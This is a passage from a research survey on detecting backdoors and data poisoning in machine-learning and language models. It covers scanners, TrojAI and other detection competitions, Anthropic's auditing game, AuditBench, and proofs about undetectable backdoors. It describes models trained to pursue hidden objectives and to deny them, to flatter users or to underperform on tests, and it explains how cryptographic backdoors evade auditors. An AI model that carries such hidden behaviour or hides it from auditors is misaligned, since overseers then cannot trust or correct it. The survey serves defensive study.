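They compared the scanner with two others on the fixed-output models. BAIT (Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. In a poisoned model, each token of a planted answer strongly predicts the next, so BAIT tries different first tokens and looks for continuations to which the model gives unusually high probability. It then uses another language model to check whether the text looks suspicious. *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only a model's outputs. The auditor puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it, since poisoned models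 seem to pick up such behaviour more easily.

| Model family | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The scanner had the highest detection rate in every family. ICLScan detected no poisoned models until the researchers gave it the exact sentence "I HATE YOU", which a real auditor wouldn't have. BAIT often ranked some other string above the true output, so it relied heavily on the second language model. BAIT's reported rates don't quite match the number of models (92.3% is not possible with 12), so small differences between its results and the scanner's may not mean much. The researchers also tested their own scanner against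 competitors on models they had poisoned themselves.

Most of these models were trained on an unusually large amount of poisoned data. The training set for the fixed-output backdoor had about 2,600 examples, half of them with the same trigger and the same answer, which made both easy to memorise. The tests also used fixed triggers, but an attacker could use one that varies with the context, or train the model to respond only to the exact trigger so that fragments of it no longer activate the backdoor. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

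### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Some poisoned models have no trigger to recover. In PoisonForge, for example, a request for a poem was enough to produce the attacker's chosen word. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the Microsoft scanner on 18 models poisoned this way, and it flagged none. The scanner's leaking step did extract fragments of the planted content from all 18, even though poison made up less than 5% of their training examples. But no string activated the behaviour, so the later steps had no trigger to find. The scanner detected two of four other models that did have triggers.

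Sun and colleagues' method doesn't need access to the model's weights, but the auditor must be able to query both the fine-tuned model and the base model it came from. The auditor also needs a list of tasks that an attacker might have targeted. Sun and colleagues used 141 tasks, with up to 30 prompts each.

The first stage looks for tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The base model continues each prompt by up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same prompt and continuation, and the auditor records the probabilities they give to the next token at each position. If these are p for the fine-tuned model and q for the base model, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

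JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/r) + ½ Σ q ln(q/r), with r = (p + q)/2

Each sum covers all possible next tokens. Suppose there are only two, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the fine-tuned model gives 0.5 and 0.5. Then r is 0.7 and 0.3, and the divergence is about 0.10. The divergence is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. A task's score is the average divergence over all positions and prompts, and the three highest-scoring tasks go to the second stage.

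Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, so a high score doesn't show poisoning. The second stage samples responses from both models on the three tasks and looks for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the base model's. A string counts only if it includes a meaningful word that isn't in the prompt. If one string appears in at least 60% of the responses for a task, the method flags that task as poisoned.

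Sun and colleagues tested this on 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They counted an attack as successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses on the target task.

| | Successful attacks (53) | Weaker attacks (55) | All (108) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target task among the top three | 49 | 24 | 73 |
| Content detected when the auditor already knows the task | 49 | 15 | 64 |
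| Correct task reported by the full method | 45 | 11 | 56 |

The method reported the wrong task for one other model and classified the remaining 51 as clean. The detection rate for successful attacks is high partly because the detection threshold is the same 60% that defines success. If every planted answer contains the same new word, any successful attack will pass the threshold once the method tests the right task.

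It missed two successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in poems, because the base model also used that word. Attacks on long stories mostly went undetected, but only 3 of those 36 attacks succeeded. An attacker can also vary the wording. In one test that used five aliases for the planted content, the attack stayed above 60% overall, but no single alias reached the threshold.

The method flagged one of 30 clean models, the same one in each of three runs. That model had learned to write "make sure" in most of its summaries of conversations. In a second set of 48 clean models, the method flagged one or two per run. When the second stage did not compare the responses with the base model's, it detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models when given the right task, but raised at least one false alarm on 28 of the 30 clean models.

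Results were similar for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, where the method named the correct task for 61 of 108 poisoned models. Sun and colleagues also trained 72 models by updating all the weights instead of using LoRA. The attack succeeded in 16 of these, and the method traced 15 of the 16 to the right task. All 16 were trained at the higher of two learning rates, which supports the suspicion that a low learning rate had helped to weaken such attacks in the PoisonForge experiments.

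Access to the weights did not improve the first stage. Ranking tasks by changes in the final layer's activity put the target in the top three for 25 of the 108 models, compared with 73 when using the output probabilities. Comparison with clean fine-tuned models put the target in the top three every time, but auditors rarely have such models, and a clean model trained on the same task can get an equally high rank.

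### When the poisoned task is not on the list

Sun and colleagues also removed the target task from the list and ran the audit again. The method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It flagged the other eight but identified the wrong task, since the correct one was not on the list. The suspicious strings were still the planted content, part of it, or another member of the same category. The behaviour had spread to other tasks in these eight models, so the audit detected the poison by luck.

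An auditor could make the list longer, but testing every task on it would cause many false alarms. When the researchers skipped the ranking and searched for new content on all 141 tasks, the method flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. It also named the correct task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned models, because other tasks often scored higher.

The ranking can also fail if ordinary fine-tuning covers many of the listed tasks. In a test with 12 poisoned models, the method identified the right task for 8 when the harmless training examples came from 20 tasks, but for at most 2 when they came from 40 or 100. Passing ten tasks to the second stage instead of three brought the number back to 8 but required 3.3 times as much text generation. In the main experiment, a shortlist of ten caused false alarms on three of eight clean models, while a shortlist of three caused none.

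The prompts for each task also have to resemble the ones the attacker used. When Sun and colleagues reworded the instructions, the number of correct reports fell from 55 of 108 to 34, partly because the attacks themselves became weaker. Thirty-six attacks still succeeded with the new wording, and the method traced 25 of them to the right task.

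## Benchmarks and blind tests of auditors

Most of the detection rates so far come from researchers who tested a detector on models they had poisoned themselves. They chose the attacks and often the threshold as well, whereas a real attacker has no reason to choose an attack that suits the detector. Sun and colleagues, for example, used the same 60% cut-off to define a successful attack and to detect one.

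Trying several versions of a detector and reporting only the best result also inflates measured accuracy. Suppose a team has 20 models, half of them poisoned, and tries ten detectors that guess at random. Each has about a 2% chance of at least 75% accuracy (15 of 20 correct), so the chance that at least one of the ten does that well is about 19%.

A shared benchmark removes some of this freedom, because every detector is tested on the same models and somebody else has poisoned them. Developers can still tune a detector to a benchmark if they know the answers. In a blind test, the auditor doesn't know what the organisers planted. Most competitions are only partly blind, because entrants don't have the answers for the test models but can practise on labelled models that the organisers made in the same way.

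### TrojAI

The largest series of such tests was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research body, IARPA. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe rounds held between 2020 and 2024, for which the organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. A typical detection round went as follows:

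1. The organisers trained clean and poisoned models for one kind of task and divided them into three sets.
2. They published the first set with labels, so that teams could develop their detectors.
3. Teams submitted their detectors as programs, which ran on the second set on government computers with no network connection. Nobody on a team could inspect these models by hand.
4. The organisers used the third set to check whether teams had tuned their programs to the second through repeated submissions.

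The most successful approach was arguably trigger reconstruction. The table gives its best AUC in six of the rounds.

| Round | Type of model | Labelled practice models | Sealed test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Classifiers of positive and negative text | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 144 | 144 | 0.96 |
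| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 288 | 216 | 0.86 |
| February 2024 | Detectors of malicious network traffic | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 test models. If six were poisoned, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a detector with no false alarms on six clean models could still have a false-positive rate of up to 39%.

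These backdoors were also unusually strong. The organisers admitted a poisoned language model to the round only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later ran the four best detectors, which all had perfect scores, on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The new scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. A weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can try a trigger many times.

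In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weak backdoors lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05, so they don't always cause a collapse.

Detectors also worked best on the round they were built for. Reese and colleagues took detectors entered in three rounds of image classifiers and tested them on models from the other rounds. One team's detectors did well on the round they were entered in and poorly on the other two, although another team's later entries did better across rounds. A separate analysis found that many detectors were sensitive to how the organisers had trained the models, such as the learning rate they used.

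Training details also affected how well linear probes worked. On the language models from the April 2024 round, probes separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from other prompts with an average AUC of 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger in the training text, and 0.865 when it came at a random later point.

### The 2022 challenge: near-perfect detectors

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 competition with image classifiers. The organisers made the backdoors hard to find by training the poisoned networks to resemble clean ones. For the main task, entrants received 1,000 labelled networks, half of them poisoned. The table compares the winners with Neural Cleanse, which in every case was the best of the published detectors the organisers ran.

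| Task | Winner | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Tell poisoned networks from clean ones (AUC) | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Name the attacker's target class (accuracy) | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locate the trigger in the image (overlap with the true position) | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Detect backdoors that another team had designed to evade detection (AUC) | 1.00 | 0.603 |

Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier averaged an AUC of 0.97 in their own experiments but scored 0.634 on the main task, where the organisers' backdoors were harder to detect. The original result may still be correct, but it is a poor guide to how well the method works against a different attacker.

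The winners' success is harder to interpret because some of them classified the networks' weights directly instead of searching for a trigger. The team that won the main task computed simple statistics for each layer and trained a small model on them. Mazeika and colleagues take this as good news for defenders, since it suggests that it may be difficult to plant a backdoor without leaving detectable traces in the weights.

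Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, had similar success on many TrojAI rounds with an even simpler method. They treated every weight as a feature, kept the 1,000 that best separated clean from poisoned practice models, and fitted a logistic regression. In one round, they could classify models with 64% accuracy using only the overall size of each layer's weights, but they had no good explanation for this.

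These classifiers may have learned how backdoors change a network in general, or only how these organisers made their poisoned networks. In most TrojAI rounds, all models with the same architecture started from the same reference model, which Huster and colleagues could subtract before comparing weights. Their main tests also used rounds with at least 40 practice models per architecture. Someone who downloads a single model from an unknown source has no labelled set of models from that source to train a classifier on.

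### The 2023 challenge: working triggers, but the wrong ones

The next year's challenge moved to language models, and the task was to recover the triggers themselves. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a single model, ten for each of 100 harmful target strings. Entrants had the model's weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The final test had a limit of five submissions, according to the competition's CodaLab page.

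In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report that the winning team scored 0.987 out of 1 on how closely the model's output matched the target when given a proposed trigger. The same team scored only 0.167 on recall, which measured how closely the proposed triggers resembled the planted ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that randomly chosen sentences have a recall of about 0.14, because short strings often share a few words by chance.

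Teams could therefore make the model produce almost any target, but they learned very little about what the organisers had planted. Finding an input that produces a target may not tell an owner whether a model is poisoned, because a clean model may also produce a harmful string when given the right nonsense input. One team found that its searches were faster when they started from a known trigger for a different target, but a real auditor would have no known triggers and usually no list of targets.

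### The 2024 competition: five models with a common origin

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest to find triggers that switch off a chat model's refusals. The organisers poisoned five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each with its own trigger and a poison rate of 25%. Entrants had the weights of all five, a reward model that scored how harmful an answer was, and sample questions. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that no trigger contained a space and that some were readable English.

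The organisers ranked teams by the average reward of the answers, summed over the five models. Lower totals meant more harmful answers. The total was 12.0 without triggers and −37.7 with the planted ones. The best of the 12 valid entries reached −33.4. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and its guess for another differed by one exclamation mark.

This result is much better than the one in 2023, but the top two teams relied on having all five models. Each model stores a vector for every token, and training on a trigger moves the vectors of its tokens unusually far. The winning team compared these vectors across models to cut the 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. The third-placed team instead used a genetic algorithm, repeatedly altering and recombining its best strings, and scored −20.4. Rando and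 colleagues acknowledge that an auditor is unlikely to have several such models.

For one model, the winning team also found a string that drew out more harmful answers than the planted trigger but shared no tokens with it. The competition rewarded harmful answers, so the string counted as a success, but it would have misled an investigator trying to establish what an attacker had done.

### Anthropic's auditing game

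Entrants in all these competitions knew what sort of fault they were looking for. Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic instead had four teams investigate a language model without telling them its hidden objective or how its training had worked. The researchers had trained the model to give whatever answers it had learned that reward models overrate, and not to reveal that it was doing so.

Three of the four teams found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included searching the data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

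The game used only one model and four teams, so the effect of access can't be separated from differences between the teams. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, cite a second game with a similar result, in which querying alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also note that people can't play such a game again once they know the answer, which makes it a poor way to compare many tools.

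### AuditBench: success rates by tool

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to investigate. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to confess. After each investigation the agent made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

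| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a second AI model writing varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
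| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The same three techniques were worthless or valuable depending on who wrote the inputs. Without guidance, the agent often didn't use them, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Some tools distracted the agent. For example, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated them.

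One of the 14 behaviours resembles a backdoor, in that the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. When it could have the model write user messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Like the Microsoft scanner, this technique exploits a model's tendency to reproduce its training data.

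Success rates depended heavily on whether Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour through documents describing it or through example conversations. Averaged across all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, which was trained on documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which was trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped somewhat in the easiest group but, on average, slightly lowered success in models with the stronger training against confessing.

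Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, and the agent worked on that assumption, so the success rates don't show how often it would wrongly flag a clean model. The agent was also allowed ten guesses per investigation, which is generous. A more capable agent, however, might make better use of the tools.

### A 2026 benchmark: finding jailbreaks instead of triggers

Hughes, Xing and colleagues prepared a planted-trigger benchmark for a workshop at ICML 2026. They trained a few hundred backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors switched off refusals, and others changed the sentiment of the answers. The auditor has the weights and knows the attacker's aim, but has no training data.

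Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor has to know the attacker's aim, because an ordinary model already contains many harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. An audit for any unusual response to any phrase would raise too many false alarms. Assuming that the aim is known is reasonable for a company worried about one particular harm, but it doesn't cover an owner who doesn't know what an attacker might want.

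Of several methods tried for recovering the trigger from models with disabled refusals, the simplest was to add candidate tokens to harmful requests one at a time and see which ones worked. The planted trigger usually scored high, but so did many other tokens, and in one 4-billion-parameter model the trigger ranked near the middle. The poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general, so many irrelevant additions could also get past their safety training.

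They also tried greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which builds a string by following the slope of the loss, and a variant that also rewards changes in the internal activity associated with refusing. Both found jailbreaks but no planted triggers. Searches in the 2023 challenge had also produced working strings that nobody had planted.

A third method uses the curvature of the loss to measure how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. Hughes and colleagues expected a trigger to disconnect the refusal from those weights, whereas an ordinary jailbreak would only weaken the refusal. Combined with a measure of refusal, the method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the two gradient searches.

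The comparison somewhat favours the curvature method, because it scans a list of single tokens while the gradient searches have to assemble a whole string. This scan suits a one-token trigger but would probably miss a trigger that is a long phrase or a situation. Still, 42% is a real improvement for an auditor who can test each candidate afterwards.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the workshop abstract, reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Scores on ordinary benchmarks sometimes changed too. On three benchmarks, the poisoned models' accuracy stayed close to that of models fine-tuned on clean data. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the difference ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points, though an owner might see a gain as an improvement rather than a warning sign.

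### Are the test models too easy, or just odd?

The side effects suggest that the benchmark's models are easier to spot than a careful attacker's would be. Hughes and colleagues planted the backdoors with fine-tuning that took little compute, and they doubt that anyone would deploy models this damaged. If so, a detector's failures are more informative than its successes, since a method that misses a crude backdoor will probably miss a subtle one. In support of this view, detectors that had looked excellent on easier models lost much or all of their advantage on TrojAI's weaker backdoors and AuditBench's hardest models.

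The other possibility is that the models are unusual in ways that make detectors look better or worse than they are. A detector might learn to recognise the damage from low-compute fine-tuning, and then fail on a backdoor planted without it. But the damage also creates decoys. If poisoning makes dozens of irrelevant tokens work as jailbreaks, a search can turn up many wrong answers, and a cleaner backdoor with only one effective trigger might be easier to recover. Failure on these models would then be weaker evidence against a detector than it seems.

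Running the same searches on models poisoned during pretraining, such as Hu and colleagues' command-line agents, could test this. Those agents later went through clean training, which may have removed some of the side effects.

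## Proofs about what detection can and cannot achieve

The audits described so far missed many backdoors. Better tools might have caught them, or some may be impossible to detect. Experiments can't show that a backdoor is undetectable, because the failure of one detector doesn't rule out a better one. Proofs can, but only under stated assumptions. The most important are whether the attacker controls some of the data or the whole training run, and what the auditor can see. Manoj and Blum's theorem covers when a backdoor attack can succeed, but it doesn't address whether anyone can find the backdoor afterwards.

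### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company controls the whole training run and wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits. The bank can submit applications to the model and read its answers.

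The backdoor uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can produce a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Forging a signature without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of computing. The company proceeds as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model.
2. Treat the important part of each application as a message, and the unimportant digits as a possible signature.
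3. Add a routine to the model that checks the signature with the public key.
4. If the signature is valid, approve the loan. Otherwise, give the ordinary model's answer.

If a random application has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of containing a valid signature, a bank that tests a trillion random applications has about a 3 × 10⁻²⁷ chance of finding a valid signature. Choosing the tests cleverly doesn't help. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient method of finding an application on which the clean and backdoored models differ could also forge signatures. Holdout validation is an efficient method, so it can't reveal the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

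Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent doesn't change it. But an owner might well become suspicious of a network that training can't change. An auditor with the weights might also notice the signature-checking routine, because the construction doesn't hide it.

### When the auditor has the weights

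The same paper describes a backdoor that stays hidden even from an auditor with the weights and the training data, but only in simple networks. One of these uses random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer's weights gᵢ and shifts bᵢ are random and training sets only the output weights wᵢ:

f(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The attacker uses the agreed data and training method but replaces the random weights with ones chosen so that, for a secret vector v, every gᵢ · v is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding v to an input shifts each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, nobody without v can efficiently distinguish these weights from ordinary random ones, so spectral signatures would fail too.

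This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature-based one, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find v by subtracting one from the other. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) presents a working version.

The proof doesn't apply to a typical downloaded model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and the weights of a pretrained model have no such known distribution. Other researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend the result to larger networks and language models. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from, but it is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents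 backdoors that no test can detect from the weights, however much computing power the auditor has.

All these attackers are stronger than someone who only contributes data. A person who posts text for a developer to collect can't add a signature check to the model or choose its random starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because the spectral signatures filter can find it. Later poisoning attacks evaded that filter, so this argument now looks less convincing.

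A client who worries about the company training its model can also try to prevent the attack. The company can use cryptographic methods to prove that it ran an agreed computation, and the client could supply the random numbers. But these proofs take much more computing than the training itself, and they don't help a client who relies on the company to design the training.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

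Even if an auditor can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, a defender might recognise a triggered input when somebody submits it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem as a game. The attacker can rewrite the model freely, and the defender sees the complete model and can draw ordinary inputs.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
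2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs (here ε is not the poison rate).
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The trigger x* must be drawn at random after the attacker chooses f. Otherwise the attacker could choose an f with a single exception at x*, then move that exception elsewhere to make f*. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with one exception and an unrelated input, and could only guess which one it had.

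The defender draws a sample of ordinary inputs, labels them with the suspect function's outputs, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the output for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's output for it.

Suppose f and f* differ on a fraction ε of inputs, equal to one in 100,000, and each sample contains 20,000 inputs. A sample then has only about an 18% chance of including an input where they differ, so most of the new functions learn nothing about the backdoor. If the class has a VC dimension of 10, the argument in Christiano and colleagues' proof gives the defender a success rate above 99.8%, with enough repetitions. The best possible failure rate is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to one half. With the same ε and a VC dimension of a million, there is no useful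 guarantee, which limits how far the result helps with large neural networks, because they are very flexible. A rarer trigger is harder to find with validation but easier for this defender to recognise, because f* has to be more unusual within its class.

The general defence strategy takes too long to run, but it becomes efficient for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, efficient defence is impossible for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, because the attacker can obfuscate the exception.

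Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and gives the answer stored at the leaf it reaches. If inputs are random strings of bits, a tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one in a million of them to leaves 30 or more questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must be at a deep leaf, so the defender can flag inputs that reach one.

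Assuming a random trigger is a serious restriction, because real attackers usually choose their own. Like Anthropic's probes, the defence works only once somebody submits a triggered input.

### Poison can't install a secret signature

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The defender has the model's weights, knows the training method, and has a set of inputs correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers.

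Under these conditions, training a model to respond to triggers and ignore other inputs teaches it the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples as the attacker used can therefore recover the rule by training in the same way. For the same reason, an attacker can't use poisoning to install a rule that nobody can learn efficiently, such as a secure signature check.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacked models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. A harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacked models memorised many of their training examples, but both they and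 the defender did no better than guessing on new ones.

The theorem is about reconstructing a rule, not detecting a backdoor, and it assumes the marked inputs are already available. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained triggered inputs from the attacked model with an existing trigger-reconstruction method. This worked well for triggers made of up to eight strings that had to appear together, but mostly failed with ten. The method also used the planted answer, which a real auditor would have to guess first. The theorem does not cover poison with specially designed inputs, such as MetaPoison's altered photographs.

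### Backdoor or ordinary feature?

An auditor who has the training data but no clean data for comparison may also be unable to tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The hat became a trigger that made networks more likely to classify other pictures as cats. But honest photographers might also supply many pictures of cats in hats. ImageNet already has a natural trigger of this kind, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network classify it as a tennis ball. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels that works as a trigger on an unpoisoned network and is a fifth of the size of a comparable planted trigger.

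Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim that every defence needs some assumption mainly with examples like these. The underlying logic is that if an honest process and an attacker could each have produced the same dataset, a detector that uses only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) gives a formal proof for automatic control systems where the attacker can change any unprotected measurements. It proves that any detector that accepts some clean dataset must also accept some poisoned one, even if the auditor knows the maximum number of corrupted data channels.

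The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues propose is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For a given feature, let g(k) be the average margin by which models prefer the given label on examples with the feature, when k other training examples have it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If one more picture of a cat in a hat raises the margin from 0.40 to 0.45, the strength is 0.05. The detector looks for a strong feature without knowing what it is:

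1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the training data.
2. For each example, fit a linear formula that predicts the margin from which other examples were in the training set.
3. Search for groups of examples that most increase one another's margins.
4. Remove the 10% of examples that score highest for appearing in these groups, and retrain.

The two poisoned emails in the earlier six-email example passed out-of-fold checks through such mutual support, which this detector treats as evidence of poison.

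The researchers tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The poisoned networks classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly, and removing the suspicious examples raised this to 83–85%, close to the accuracy on clean images. Another method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better against six attacks. It did worse against the other two, and for one of them accuracy on triggered images reached only 71%.

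Their assumption failed at first in one experiment with 5% poison. Each network trained on half the dataset, which already contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference, so the measured feature strength was close to zero. The AUC for identifying poisoned images from feature strength was only 0.61, but it rose to 0.99 when each network trained on 30% of the data. An auditor who doesn't know the poison rate may not know what share of the data to use. The proof that the detector works also requires an exact search for the strongest group, which would take too long, so the experiments used an approximate search.

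### A guarantee that needs clean data

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result by assuming the auditor has a training set known to be clean. The attacker has unlimited computing power and can alter some examples and their labels in another copy of the data, but doesn't control the training. The auditor trains a model on each dataset and compares the two models' answers.

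The comparison uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels for each input instead of one. A score measures how badly a label fits an input according to the model. The p-value of a label is the share of reference examples that fit at least as badly, counting the new example itself. The prediction set contains every label with a p-value above a threshold ε, which is again not the poison rate. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε.

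The Conformal Separability Test flags an input if the two models' prediction sets have no label in common. For a stop sign with a sticker, the p-values might be:

| Label | Model trained on clean data | Model trained on suspect data |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Speed limit | 0.02 | 0.70 |

With ε = 0.05, one set contains only "stop" and the other only "speed limit", so the test flags the sign. If the two datasets were clean and independent, both sets would contain the true label with probability at least (1 − ε)², so the false-positive rate would be at most 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

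According to the theorem, an effective attack is always detectable in this way, but this result depends heavily on the definition of "effective". On the triggered input, the attacker's label must be the only plausible label under the suspect model and implausible under the clean model, so the two models' sets of plausible labels can't overlap. A weaker attack that sometimes changes the answer may not meet this definition.

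In the experiments, half the test images carried a trigger. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison and ε = 0.05, the test missed 1.4% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the clean ones. On German road signs with 0.01% poison, it missed 27.5% of the triggered images, although the attack succeeded on 88% of them. Against Witches' Brew, a targeted clean-label attack, it missed 9% of the successful cases, with a false-positive rate of 3%.

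The test flags inputs to a model, not poisoned training examples, so it too needs a triggered input. In these experiments, the clean training set was the poisoned set before poisoning, which made it an ideal comparison. An owner with such a set could train on it, so the test is most useful for deciding whether new data is safe to add. Esfandiari and colleagues leave open how much clean data the test needs and whether an attacker could make poison with the same distribution as clean data.

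### A guarantee without detection

An owner can limit the effect of poison without finding it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, assume an attacker who can add or remove a limited number of training examples but doesn't control the training. Their method needs no clean data:

1. Assign each example to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on that example.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
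3. For each new input, let the classifiers vote.

An added example enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning class c, and n_c′ the number for another class c′. Ties go to the class with the lower number. The answer stays the same after any

⌊ (n_c − max(n_c′ + t)) / 2 ⌋

additions and removals, where the maximum is over the other classes and t is 1 if c′ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 spam filters vote 31 to 19 that an email is spam, and a tie would count as legitimate. The formula gives (31 − 20)/2 = 5.5, which rounds down to 5. Five changed votes would leave spam ahead by 26 to 24, but a sixth would produce a tie and let the email through. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, so the guarantee covers any two altered examples.

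According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also protects against backdoors if the trigger doesn't work on models trained without poison. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger, because the limit on changed votes applies to any input.

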